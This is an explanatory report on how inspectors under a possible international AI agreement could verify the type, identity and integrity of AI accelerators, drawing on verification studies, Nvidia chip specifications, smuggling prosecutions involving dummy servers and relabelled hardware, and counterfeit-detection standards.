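# Authenticating AI accelerators during inspections

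## What an inspector has to establish about a chip

An AI accelerator, usually called an AI chip, is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large tables of numbers that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H200, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. Authenticating a chip means checking that it is what its owner says it is. Electronics buyers routinely do an easier version of this. The task is harder for an inspector sent to a data center under an international agreement on AI, who has to decide whether the owner's list of chips is true when the owner may have a reason to lie.

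No agreement to inspect AI accelerators is in force, but researchers have outlined several. Many rely on counting accelerators, because a large AI model needs thousands of them and because a chip, unlike code, is in only one place at a time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a possible treaty under which states would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation. They would also keep data-center-grade chips in declared places and make sure that the chips retained whatever design features the treaty required. Baker offers this as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy.

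The inspector's job is difficult because the inspected side, meaning the state or company whose data center it is, controls nearly everything in the room. It runs the building, the power, the network and the host computers, that is, the server processors and software through which anyone normally reaches an accelerator. So when an inspector queries a chip to identify it, the answer passes through systems that the party under suspicion controls. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, tell their readers to imagine the most capable states as opponents, with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks.

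### From die to server

The smallest unit is the die, a piece of silicon. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures just over eight square centimetres and has 80 billion transistors. The manufacturer joins the die to stacks of fast memory in a sealed unit called the package. The package sits on a small circuit board with its own power supply parts, and together they form the module, which plugs into a server. A typical H100 server holds eight modules, fast links between them, and two host processors. Servers fill racks, and a large site can have hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

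An inspector walking down an aisle sees only the fronts of the servers. Before the inspector can see an accelerator module, someone has to shut the server down, slide it out, open it and remove the cooling hardware. Even then, the circuits on the die are not visible.

### Type, identity, integrity

Take one line from an owner's list: this serial number, an H100, rack 14. An inspector who accepts it accepts three claims at once.

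An inspector has to establish three things about a chip. The first is its type, which must match the product name and specification the inspected side declared. The second is its individual identity, that it is the exact unit on the list and not another chip of the same model. The third is its integrity, that nobody has changed it. Baker defines integrity a little more broadly, as having the hardware features the agreement calls for, through proper design as well as the absence of tampering.

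A chip can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. A genuine, unmodified H100 may not be the one on the list, which could be in use somewhere else. The right unit may have been listed under a false model name from the start. A chip can also be the right model and the right unit but have a required safeguard switched off.

An inspector has to establish which individual chip is present, because one H100 is as good as another. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips tend to be fungible without robust identifiers. A register of chips that can't be told apart is of little use for tracking them. An owner with two sites and only enough chips for one could show the same hardware at both by trucking it between them, if the visits were a few days apart.

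Baker's wider definition of integrity matters because a chip may have lacked a feature since it left the factory, in which case the inspector will find no trace of tampering. To detect the missing feature, she needs a golden reference, which is a sample, image or measurement that she knows to be genuine and can compare with the chip. She can probably get one if her own country's industry designed the chip. But if she is an American inspecting Huawei Ascends, or a Chinese inspector examining Nvidia modules in Texas, the party that knows the true design belongs to the inspected side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, since a designer whom the inspector does not trust might state false performance figures.

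How sure an inspector has to be of a chip's integrity depends on how many altered chips a violation requires. Harack and colleagues say in a footnote that random checks constrain violations well if they require a great many altered chips. When a single altered chip could do the damage, for example by letting an outsider into a protected cluster full of secret data, they consider it infeasible to guard against the danger by inspecting finished hardware.

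### A model is more than a die

Establishing a chip's type takes more than reading its label, because a model name refers to both a piece of silicon, called a die, and its configuration. The configuration includes how many of the die's processing units are switched on, how much memory sits beside it, and how fast it may exchange data with neighbouring chips. The manufacturer fixes some of these settings with fuses, microscopic switches that can be set only once. Others may sit in firmware, the low-level software that runs on the accelerator and controls its start-up and functions.

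Much of this has an innocent explanation. The die in the H100 has 144 processing units, but large dies usually have defects, so Nvidia sells the server version with 132 units working. Limiting what a die can do also lets a company make several products from it, and US export rules gave Nvidia a strong incentive to do so. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of accelerators that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later the US government changed the rule so that arithmetic speed alone could make a chip subject to it, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

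| | H100 (server module) | H800 (server module) | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing units switched on | 132 | 132 | 78 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Link to other accelerators, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 |

The H100 and the H800 have the same values in every row but the last. (Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI rarely uses.) An inspector who timed a single chip on AI work would see no difference between them, so she would have to measure traffic between two chips to tell them apart.

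The H20 does matrix arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's rate, yet it has more memory, and the memory is faster. An inspector who ranked the two chips by memory would therefore put the H20 first. Counting processing units would also mislead. The H20 has 59% as many units switched on as the H100, so to reach only 15% of the speed, each unit must do matrix arithmetic at roughly a quarter of the rate of an H100 unit. A picture of the silicon would not show this limit if the circuits were all still there.

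Nvidia has also made an upgraded version of the H100. The H200 uses the same die and has the same arithmetic performance, but comes with 141 gigabytes of faster memory.

Confirming that a product contains a genuine Nvidia die of the right generation establishes its type, but is nearly useless for determining what the chip can do. An inspector also needs to know whether each limit on the chip is set in a fuse or in firmware, which Nvidia does not appear to have published for these products. A fused limit is close to permanent, but a firmware limit lasts only as long as that firmware stays installed, so the inspector has to consider what the chip could do a week after she leaves.

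### False declarations that could pay

An owner would gain something from each of the following lies under an agreement that counts or restricts accelerators.

- A dummy stands in for a diverted chip. The real accelerator is at work in some undeclared place, and an object of the right shape fills its slot. There is already at least one alleged case in smuggling, with dummy servers.
- The owner declares a strong chip as a weak one. Suppose a site lists 10,000 H20s and the modules are really H100s. The declared capacity is about 1.5 quintillion operations per second and the true capacity about 9.9 quintillion. For work that arithmetic speed limits, the owner could finish a full day's worth of declared computing in about three and a half hours and have the rest of the day for something else.
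- The owner declares a weak chip as a strong one. This looks like boasting, but it pays when the owner owes strong chips: when it has moved H100s elsewhere and must fill their places, or when it has promised to put a certain number under monitoring or to destroy them. A weak chip makes a better stand-in than a dummy, because it switches on and computes.
- The chip is the right unit and the right model, with a required feature disabled. Baker and colleagues count it as tampering if an owner merely turns off secure boot, the feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, even where the manufacturer meant it to be optional.
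- Two chips share one identity. One sits in the declared hall and the other does not, and the register counts a single chip. Scher and Thiergart describe the digital version. If someone extracts the secret key with which a chip proves who it is, other chips can pretend to be that chip, and any report of its location becomes worthless.

Buyers of commercial electronics have a lot of practical experience in spotting counterfeit chips, but inspectors can't adopt their methods unchanged, because those methods are designed to catch chips presented as better than they are. Commercial counterfeiters want a higher price, so they nearly always pass off a part as something better, such as a used part as new, a slow grade as a fast one, or an old graphics card as a recent one. Buyers therefore look for wear and for parts that fail to reach their rated speed.

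Under an agreement, declaring a strong chip as a weak one may well be the most valuable of the five lies, and such checks would miss it because the chip easily meets its stated rating. Reversing the check to look for excess speed is not simple, because a chip that runs slowly during a test may still be able to run faster. A checking routine taken from the trade would therefore tend towards false accepts (passing chips that should fail) in the case that most worries an arms-control inspector.

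The two settings also differ in who holds the chip. A buyer who suspects a fake can test it on her own bench with her own computer, far from the seller, and can even cut one open. An inspector has to examine a chip that is attached to the inspected party's computer, with that party present and a customer's workload waiting to restart.

### What the verification studies ask of inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors of a data center would look at, and three of its items match the three claims almost exactly. Inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, verify that only approved chip models are in use, and look for evidence of tampering. The paper's precedents are New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year on each side, and the individually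 numbered seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both are politically encouraging, but they help less with the chip itself because a chip, unlike a missile, can come in three versions that differ by a fuse setting.

In Baker's description of a visit, inspectors pick a random sample of identifiers from the list, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is present. Baker suggests that storage sites hold chips for a minimum period, because a site could otherwise claim that it had shipped out any chip it could not or would not show the day before the visit. To check for tampering, inspectors would follow the same procedure but examine the chips for signs of tampering in the last step. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to random inspections from a chip's manufacture to its destruction, perhaps backed by cameras and by identifiers that are hard to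 fake.

Inspectors have to sample, because there are millions of AI chips and Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to inspect them all fully at frequent intervals. They would have inspectors verify a data center's hardware at the outset, recheck small portions of it after maintenance or a challenge from the other side, and make random visits. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors, but its effectiveness depends on how reliably they can recognise a false chip when they examine one. If one chip in a hundred is false and inspectors draw 300 at random, an examination that never misses gives them a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. If the examination recognises only one false chip in ten, the chance drops to about 26%, and if it recognises none, a larger sample doesn't help.

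The studies contain little detail on how inspectors would examine a chip. Baker's account of the tampering check ends with "inspectors then verifying that the chips have not been tampered with", and the corresponding item in Wasil and colleagues is a single line. Harack and colleagues write that an owner can prove the identity and configuration of its hardware by "well-established methods". Just before that, they cite Baker's study for the inspection precedents. Baker counts three layers of defence against tampering (inspections, video surveillance and human sources). He rates the inspections, combined with checks that few chips have gone missing, as apparently able to detect an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. That rate is hard to use because nobody has written down the procedure. The analogy with nuclear inspections supports the access and the sampling, but does not show how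 to recognise an altered accelerator.

Scher and Thiergart give the most explicit feasibility estimates. They rate checking the identity and number of chips in a data center as highly feasible, with less than a year needed to put it in place. In a separate entry, they estimate one to three years for chips with a robust identity, such as a protected secret key or a physical fingerprint, and note that basic serial numbers "are not adversarially robust". The check available within a year therefore seems to rely on serial numbers, which by their own account would not hold against the opponent they have in mind. They also rate checking for tampering as easy if the chips have good tamper-evident features, but estimate that getting such chips would take one to five years.

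"High" in their scheme means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and all the estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They say they have low confidence in most of the numbers. Some of the longer estimates also allow for new hardware. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million H100s at about $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues come closest to a method for establishing a chip's type. An inspector who distrusts the stated specifications could check them approximately by comparing the new device with known ones. For a precise check, she could remove the chip's layers one at a time, scan each under a microscope to work out how much the circuits can do in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately. The precise check destroys the chip, but inspectors can still learn something about the others if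 they choose which chips to destroy at random, as Baker and colleagues propose.

Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They know of no non-destructive technique for imaging tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no way to prove that two chips are identical, so even dozens of clean samples would not guarantee that the next chip is clean. The two views are closer than they look, because random destruction is good evidence against a change that affects a large share of the chips, provided the scan can detect it, but weak evidence against a rare one. Random destruction still doesn't help with most of an inspector's ordinary work, because she will want to pass or fail particular chips that must go back into service the same afternoon. Baker implicitly acknowledges this gap, since the study's list of preparations necessary before any treaty includes developing secure,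 affordable methods for verifying hardware once inspectors have access to it.

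## Labels, serial numbers and software readouts

The easiest check an inspector can make on an open server is to read the serial numbers and compare them with the owner's list. This takes seconds and needs only a barcode scanner. Baker's random sampling relies on this check unless the chips carry a stronger identifier than a serial number.

### Where an accelerator carries its identity

An accelerator's identity sits in at least six places, which differ mainly in who can change them.

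| Place | What it usually holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the carton, server or module | Serial number, part number, barcode or QR code | Anyone with a label printer |
| Laser mark on the package | Maker, product code, date or batch code | Anyone with the right workshop tools |
| Memory chip on the module's circuit board | Serial number, part number, some settings | The maker, and others who have its tools or the skill to work on the board |
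| Firmware | Version number, product details, operating limits | Only the maker, if the chip insists on the maker's signature; otherwise the owner |
| Fuses on the die | A number unique to that die; which units work | The factory, once |
| The server's management controller | Its own copy of the inventory | The owner and the server's maker |

The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main circuit board. Administrators use it to start, stop and monitor the server remotely, and it works even when the server is off.

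Nvidia calls the memory on the module's board the inforom. Each module also has an electronic serial number, which should match the printed one, and a longer electronic identifier that appears on no label. Nvidia describes both as immutable. Customers can't change them with the commands Nvidia provides, but a state with a workshop could use other methods.

Fuses are the most permanent of the six, but nobody can read them by looking at the module. The number stored in them reaches the inspector through the firmware and the host computer, which the inspected side largely controls.

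The sticker and the board memory should hold the same serial number, so moving a sticker to another module creates a mismatch. An inspector can find it by switching the module on and comparing the two numbers, but in a warehouse full of closed boxes she can read only the sticker.

### The Super Micro warehouse

The best-documented case of people staging a label check on AI hardware comes from a smuggling prosecution. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia accelerators. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Sending these servers to China requires an American licence, and neither the men nor the company had one. The account below is the prosecutors', taken mostly from the Department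 of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

A company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, ordered servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. (The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought. The department gives no total for what reached China.)

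Company-1 then had a problem that an arms-control inspector will recognise: it had servers on its books that were not in its warehouse.

Super Micro's export compliance staff noticed how much Company-1 was buying, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

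For an audit in August 2025, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummies, non-working physical replicas of Super Micro servers. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If they had been real servers with the usual eight modules each, they would have held nearly 17,000 accelerators. One auditor may not have seen the dummies. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported the allegation that Sun supplied photos and videos of them while this auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

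Some of the same dummies were there for a second visit, by the US Department of Commerce, in December 2025. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies, moved serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them, all without special equipment. Surveillance cameras recorded this the day before the inspection, December 18 according to EconoTimes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

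On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea does not necessarily admit every detail in the indictment, so it is safest to treat the stickers as still an allegation, though one supported by film. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). At the start of December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027 and that Sun would be sentenced on September 8, 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company too.

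If the account is right, the August audit worked as a label check is meant to. The auditors counted boxes with the right markings and got the right number. The people who staged the warehouse also controlled the building and access to it, as the inspected side would under an agreement. Two of the three worked for the manufacturer, so the auditors faced colleagues who knew what auditors would look for. The evidence of sticker-moving that prosecutors published came from cameras, which gives some support to the video surveillance in Baker's scheme.

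### Real chips under an invented brand

The other well-documented case, centred on Houston, reverses the deception, with genuine chips and false labels. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Together with others, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had falsified the shipping papers. The relabelling is alleged in related charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, which were unproven when the department announced them in December 2025.

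In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement, Commerce Department agent Christopher O'Neill says that Gong hired so-called engineers to "test and inspect" goods in New Jersey warehouses, but that their real job was to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand the agents could find no trace of. In a group chat, one participant asked for the measurements of the barcode and the Nvidia trademark so that two new labels would cover exactly those parts. When an undercover agent visited one warehouse in May 2025 and asked a worker why they were changing the labels, the worker said it was for "export purposes".

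By the next day, the boxes were labeled "Adapter Group", with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. Somebody had put fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape. The labels listed Taiwan as the place of origin, although a chat message a few days earlier had specified "Made in China" for the modules. An inspector who compared several labels might have noticed the mismatch.

The agents detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million, and made an inventory, which appears in the statement against Yuan by a second agent, Tyler Fox. Most of the list is specific, down to 91 baseboards for H200s (a baseboard is the large circuit board that carries eight modules). But Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, also lists 23 Nvidia baseboards as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The false labels left these boards unidentified even though the agents were specialists who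 had the hardware in their own custody, with no hostile owner present. They could presumably have identified the boards with more work, but a criminal complaint does not need that much detail.

The smugglers could identify the disguised goods because they had printed instructions that showed the original Nvidia labels and the relabelled boards. They believed that the undercover agent had stolen the shipment, so they offered him $1 million to release it and insisted on checking the goods first. Six people came with the instructions, opened every box and counted the contents. Their inventory also listed 91 H200 baseboards.

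An owner can use dummies with genuine labels to hide that chips are missing from a declared site, but can also keep real chips out of the count by labeling them as something else, such as adapters. An arms-control inspector who works down the owner's list will have no reason to open a box of adapters, so she needs the right to examine items that are not on the list, at least a few of them at random.

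An inspector should also count a missing label as a failed check rather than as missing data. For another batch, according to Fox, Yuan told a worker not to use the fake labels because they might look suspicious. The worker removed Nvidia's labels and left the chips unlabeled.

### From the query to the answer

An inspector who distrusts stickers can ask for an electronic answer. On an Nvidia server this usually means nvidia-smi, a small program that comes with Nvidia's driver, the software through which an operating system controls the accelerator. One typed command lists every accelerator in the server with its product name, serial number, unique identifier and firmware version. Between the keyboard and the screen, roughly this happens:

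1. The server's operating system starts the program, which is an ordinary file on the server's disk.
2. The program hands the request to a library of Nvidia's management functions, which hands it to the driver.
3. The driver sends the request to the accelerator over PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer and the devices inside it.
4. Firmware on the accelerator looks up the values, some in the board's memory and some in the die's fuses, and sends them back.
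5. The driver and the library turn codes into readable text, and the program prints the text on the screen.

The inspected side owns the disk, operating system, driver and screen, and has administrator access to all of them. Only the fourth step happens somewhere that the chip's maker may have locked, and the inspector never sees that step. She sees a line of text that has passed through several layers of the inspected side's software. That software could display "H100" on a computer with no accelerator, or relay an accurate description of a genuine H100 in another building.

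PCI Express provides a more basic readout than nvidia-smi. When a server starts, it reads two hexadecimal numbers from every PCI Express device, one for the maker and one for the product. Nvidia's maker number is 10de, and the product number, or device ID, is 2330 for the H100 server module, 2324 for the H800 and 2329 for the H20. The device ID therefore separates products that share a die, which a photograph of the silicon might not do. This readout also involves less software than nvidia-smi, because it doesn't need Nvidia's driver. But the operating system still reports the numbers, and the product name beside them usually comes from a text file on the server's disk.

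Cloud companies routinely run customers' work in virtual machines, which are simulated computers where the company's own software determines what devices appear. One real accelerator can appear as several smaller ones. An inspector who logs into a virtual machine is therefore reading the cloud company's description of its hardware, including the device IDs.

The third common readout avoids the host's operating system. Redfish is an industry standard for managing servers over a network, and a management controller that supports it can list the server's parts, often with a model and serial number for each accelerator. The controller collects this information over its own wiring, and an inspector could plug in her own laptop and request the list. But the owner holds the controller's administrator password and can usually install new firmware on it. Some of the largest data center operators write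 that firmware themselves.

Labels, serial numbers and software readouts are worth comparing because they reach the inspector by different routes, and a careless owner may alter one and forget another. A mismatch is real evidence against the owner's declaration. Agreement is much weaker evidence for it, since the owner controls most of each route and may have altered all three to match.

An inspector could start the server from her own disk, with her own operating system and driver. This would remove most of the first, second and fifth steps from the inspected side's control, leaving only the server's start-up firmware, the management controller and the accelerator's own firmware. The inspected side would have a fair reason to refuse, though, because the inspector's disk could easily be used to steal secrets from the server.

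### What happened with graphics cards

Buyers of cheap graphics cards faced a similar problem years ago. Sellers on online marketplaces altered the firmware of old Nvidia cards, many of them designed around 2010, so that each card identified itself as a model several years newer. The buyer's computer displayed the newer name because it read the name from the card. Buyers found out only when a game ran badly or not at all.

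In some cases, hobbyists also changed the device ID, making consumer cards report themselves as much more expensive professional ones, and some professional features then worked. This complicates inspections because a product's name and abilities can both depend on a setting, which can overstate or understate the hardware.

In 2018 the developers of GPU-Z, a free program that displays a graphics card's details, added a warning for fakes. When the firmware gave a false name, the program identified the older die and displayed the word "FAKE" before the name. This worked well because the program ran on the buyer's own computer, an advantage that an inspector lacks.

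The dies that GPU-Z looked for all dated from 2012 or earlier, which fits with Nvidia starting to sign its firmware afterward. To sign software, a company computes a number from the software and a secret key. A chip can check the number with a matching public key, and the check fails if anybody has altered the software even slightly. From about the 2016 generation, Nvidia's consumer cards would normally refuse to run altered firmware, and its data center accelerators now check signatures when they start. Disguising an old card by changing its firmware became much harder, although sellers can still put false marks on the package.

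Signed software has not always kept restrictions in place. In 2023 enthusiasts released tools that bypassed some restrictions on consumer cards, mostly those of the 2018 generation and earlier. In 2021 Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, and said that the card's firmware, driver and silicon checked one another to enforce the limit. A few weeks later Nvidia lifted the limit by mistake when it released a test driver, so no outsider had to forge a signature. A limit that depends on signed software therefore also depends on the holder of the signing key choosing to keep it and making no mistakes.

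The value of a firmware signature to an inspector depends heavily on who holds the signing key. For an H100 in Shanghai, an American company holds the key, so a Chinese owner who wants to change the firmware has to defeat the signature. For a Huawei Ascend in the same building, the key belongs to a Chinese company, which could sign a special version for its own government. An American inspector would gain almost nothing from checking that signature, because it would be valid.

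Signed firmware controls which code goes into the chip, but it doesn't protect the chip's answers, so the text on the inspector's screen is as easy to alter as before. To protect an answer, the chip has to sign it with its own secret key, which is the idea behind attestation.

### What switching a machine on would have shown

Simple checks are still useful. The replicas in the Super Micro case did not work, so an auditor who had plugged one in and tried to start it would have found within minutes that it was a dummy, regardless of the sticker on it.

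An inspector of a storage site can test a random sample of servers, since she could not switch them all on. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 of them would need around 21 megawatts, far more than an ordinary warehouse has. If every server is a dummy, testing one is enough to find out. If one in twenty is a dummy, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one. At 15 minutes per server, testing 60 takes 15 hours on one bench or less than four hours on four. The inspector has to choose the servers herself and stay with them from the shelf to the bench, because an owner who knows the sample in advance can make sure those 60 work.

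Switching machines on rules out the cheapest deception, an empty case with a good label, and seems well worth an hour of any inspection. A cheater could instead build a dummy with a cheap computer inside that starts up and displays the right names. This would pass the power-on check, but it would cost more than an empty case, and it would have to draw power, give off heat and produce plausible answers to every question the inspector thinks of. It would fail as soon as the inspector ran a demanding workload on it and timed the result.

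### Checking the numbers against the maker's records

A serial number is much more useful when the inspector can look it up. Chip makers need records of the numbers they have issued, if only to handle warranty claims, and server makers commonly record which parts went into which machine. Checking a serial number against these records can reveal several kinds of problem.

- The number does not exist. SANDKYAN's invented serial numbers would presumably fail in this way. So would a scanning error, so she should read the label again before she accuses anyone.
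- The number belongs to another model. If H100s declared as H20s still have their original numbers, the registry would expose the lie without any test of speed. The owner would have to replace the numbers too, everywhere the inspector might look.
- The number belongs to another buyer, perhaps in another country. This may be an innocent resale, but the owner should have the papers.
- The number appears twice. Two chips are sharing one identity, or somebody has listed one chip at two sites.

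Comparing serial numbers can reveal a duplicate only when both copies are listed. An owner with two declared sites would be foolish to use the same numbers at both, since a computer can compare the lists in a second. If one copy is at an undeclared site, that copy is not listed, and the registry does not reveal the duplication.

The Super Micro warehouse would have been a hard case for the same reason. The deception would seem to require that the stickers on the dummies bore the numbers of the servers that Company-1 had really bought. If they did, every number was genuine, belonged to the right model and could be traced to the right buyer. Users of the real servers in China might have exposed the deception by asking for repairs under warranty. But Nvidia told Gerut (2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*) that it provides no service or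 support for diverted systems, so those users had little reason to ask.

A registry can show that chips are missing, which examining a single chip cannot. If the maker's records show 40,000 H100s sold into a country and the country declares 36,000, the inspector knows to look for the other 4,000, even if all 36,000 pass inspection. This works only if the sales records are complete and chips cannot cross the border unrecorded. The smuggling cases show that the second condition cannot be relied on.

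It also matters who keeps the records. An inspector would naturally check a server's serial number against the server maker's registry, but in the Super Micro case two of the accused held senior posts at the server maker. Nvidia would have had separate records of the modules inside, which is a good reason to check both. With domestic Chinese accelerators, an American inspector would be comparing the inspected side's list with another list from the same country. She could ask for the registry before the owner knows which sites she will visit, so that nobody can adjust the records to match what is in the hall. That helps only with later changes, because a maker that planned to cheat from the start could leave chips out of the registry.

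Nor does any registry help with integrity. A chip keeps its serial number when somebody turns off a safeguard.

Honest owners will fail some of these checks too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty accelerators interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. Technicians at a site of that size regularly swap modules between servers, send some back to the maker and receive replacements with different numbers, and the records are updated later. So an inspector who looks up every module in a large hall should expect to find some in a different server from the one listed, and a few missing from the registry. She needs the repair log as well as the registry, and the owner needs an agreed number of days to update the registry.

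## Examining the package and the silicon

An inspector who distrusts a chip's labels and readouts can examine the chip itself. She can measure it, X-ray it, photograph it in infrared light, or open it and look at the circuits with an electron microscope. The electronics industry has done most of this for about twenty years to catch counterfeit parts, so procedures and laboratories with trained staff already exist.

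### Seven classes of counterfeit

The industry's main standard for testing suspect parts is AS6171, published by SAE International, an engineering body. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), an overview by the chair of the committee responsible for the standard, lists seven classes of counterfeit. For each class, the right-hand column below gives the most similar deception under an agreement on AI chips.

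| Class | What the trade means by it | Nearest lie to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part, cleaned up and sold as new | None, since nearly every chip in a data center is used |
| Remarked | A lesser part with a better part's markings | A weak chip declared as a strong one, or the reverse |
| Overproduced | Extra parts that a factory made beyond its contract | Real chips missing from the sales records |
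| Out of specification or defective | A part that failed the maker's tests | A reject in the slot of a diverted chip |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of a design | A look-alike in the slot of a diverted chip |
| Forged documentation | A part with false papers | A false entry in the register |
| Tampered | A part that somebody altered to do something hidden or to perform differently | A chip without a required safeguard |

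Recycled parts make up more than 80% of the counterfeit market, according to *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), so specialists in counterfeit detection have become good at spotting wear. Wear is of very little use to an arms-control inspector, however, because a declared H100 may have spent two years running hot in legitimate use. Overproduced chips come off the same production line as the legal ones, so examining them under a microscope will not reveal anything wrong, and only factory and sales records could expose them.

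Tampering matters most for integrity, but the standards cover it worst. According to the scope reproduced in ERAI's *Standards*, a list kept by a company that tracks counterfeit parts, the current version of AS6171 is not designed to detect tampering, though its tests may happen to catch it. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) still listed the 2018 version as current in April 2026, with a full update in progress. The update adds electron microscopy, whole circuit-board assemblies and "netlist assurance", in which an analyst recovers the wiring plan from a physical chip and checks it for unwanted behaviour.

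### A laboratory's usual tests

Two other standards cover the steps before parts go to a laboratory. AS5553, which SAE revised in November 2025, sets out how organisations that buy parts should avoid counterfeits and handle any they find. IDEA-STD-1010, from an association of independent distributors, sets criteria for examining parts by eye. The version on ERAI's list dates from April 2011.

Under AS6171, the laboratory chooses its tests according to the risk. If the risk is unknown, the standard provides a default set of tests for complex parts. The laboratory first looks over every part in the lot, then takes a sample for closer examination. It checks the sampled parts for altered markings and resurfacing, measures them, and identifies their materials by X-ray fluorescence (the X-rays that each element emits when irradiated). It also takes an ordinary X-ray image, runs a simple electrical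 test, and opens some parts to examine the die. Opening is best left until last because it destroys the part.

The target for this set of tests is 65% confidence of detection, which is not a measured success rate. The standard covers 69 kinds of defect, from faint traces of old markings to missing wires. Azarian's list of what the field still needs includes unbiased data on how well the tests catch counterfeits of different types and workmanship. An inspector therefore seems to have no published error rates for the package tests to use in a sampling calculation. The best measured rates come from electron microscopy.

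### From the surface inwards

The times below are rough, and they assume that somebody has already taken off the cooling hardware.

| Method | What it can show | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope and surface tests | Altered markings, sanding, new coatings | Minutes | Yes, with small marks |
| Measurement | Size and number of dies and memory stacks | Minutes | Yes |
| X-ray picture | Outlines and solder joints inside the package | Minutes | Usually |
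| CT scan | The same in three dimensions | An hour or more | Usually |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, gaps, layers that have come apart | Minutes to an hour | Yes |
| Infrared photography | Layout of the large blocks on the die | Minutes | Yes |
| Electron microscopy | Individual logic cells | Days per square millimetre | No |

A re-marked part often has traces of its old marking, a fresh coating, or a surface texture that differs between top and bottom. Laboratories look for these signs under magnification, test whether the marking is permanent, and scrape the surface. Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* puts these checks near the start of the work. They suit plastic packages, so they reveal less on an accelerator such as the H100, whose package top is mostly bare silicon. If the chip's maker is on the inspected side, it can also apply false markings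 with the same machine it uses for true ones.

An X-ray image shows the size of the die and the metal around it, which is enough to expose an empty package, but it doesn't show the circuits because silicon is nearly transparent to ordinary X-rays. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* has the laboratory compare each image with one of a genuine part. It also warns that X-rays, though normally harmless, can destroy certain types of device, so an owner with expensive memory stacks would want a limit on the dose. A CT scan, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional image, could show whether all the connections between die and memory are present.

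Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound, typically above 10 megahertz, into a part and record the echoes from each layer. Cracks and separated layers may mean that somebody mishandled, altered or previously used the part, according to SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy (AM) Test Methods* (2016). Previous use is not a violation here, but the method might also show that somebody had removed a die or a memory stack and put it back. The part usually has to sit in water during the scan, which few operators would want for a module worth tens of thousands of dollars.

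### What the outline gives away

Once the heat sink is off, an inspector can easily tell some chips apart by counting and measuring the dies and memory stacks. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies and eight memory stacks in one package, while the H100 has one large die and room for six stacks. A gaming card's die would also be easy to recognize because it has no memory stacks beside it.

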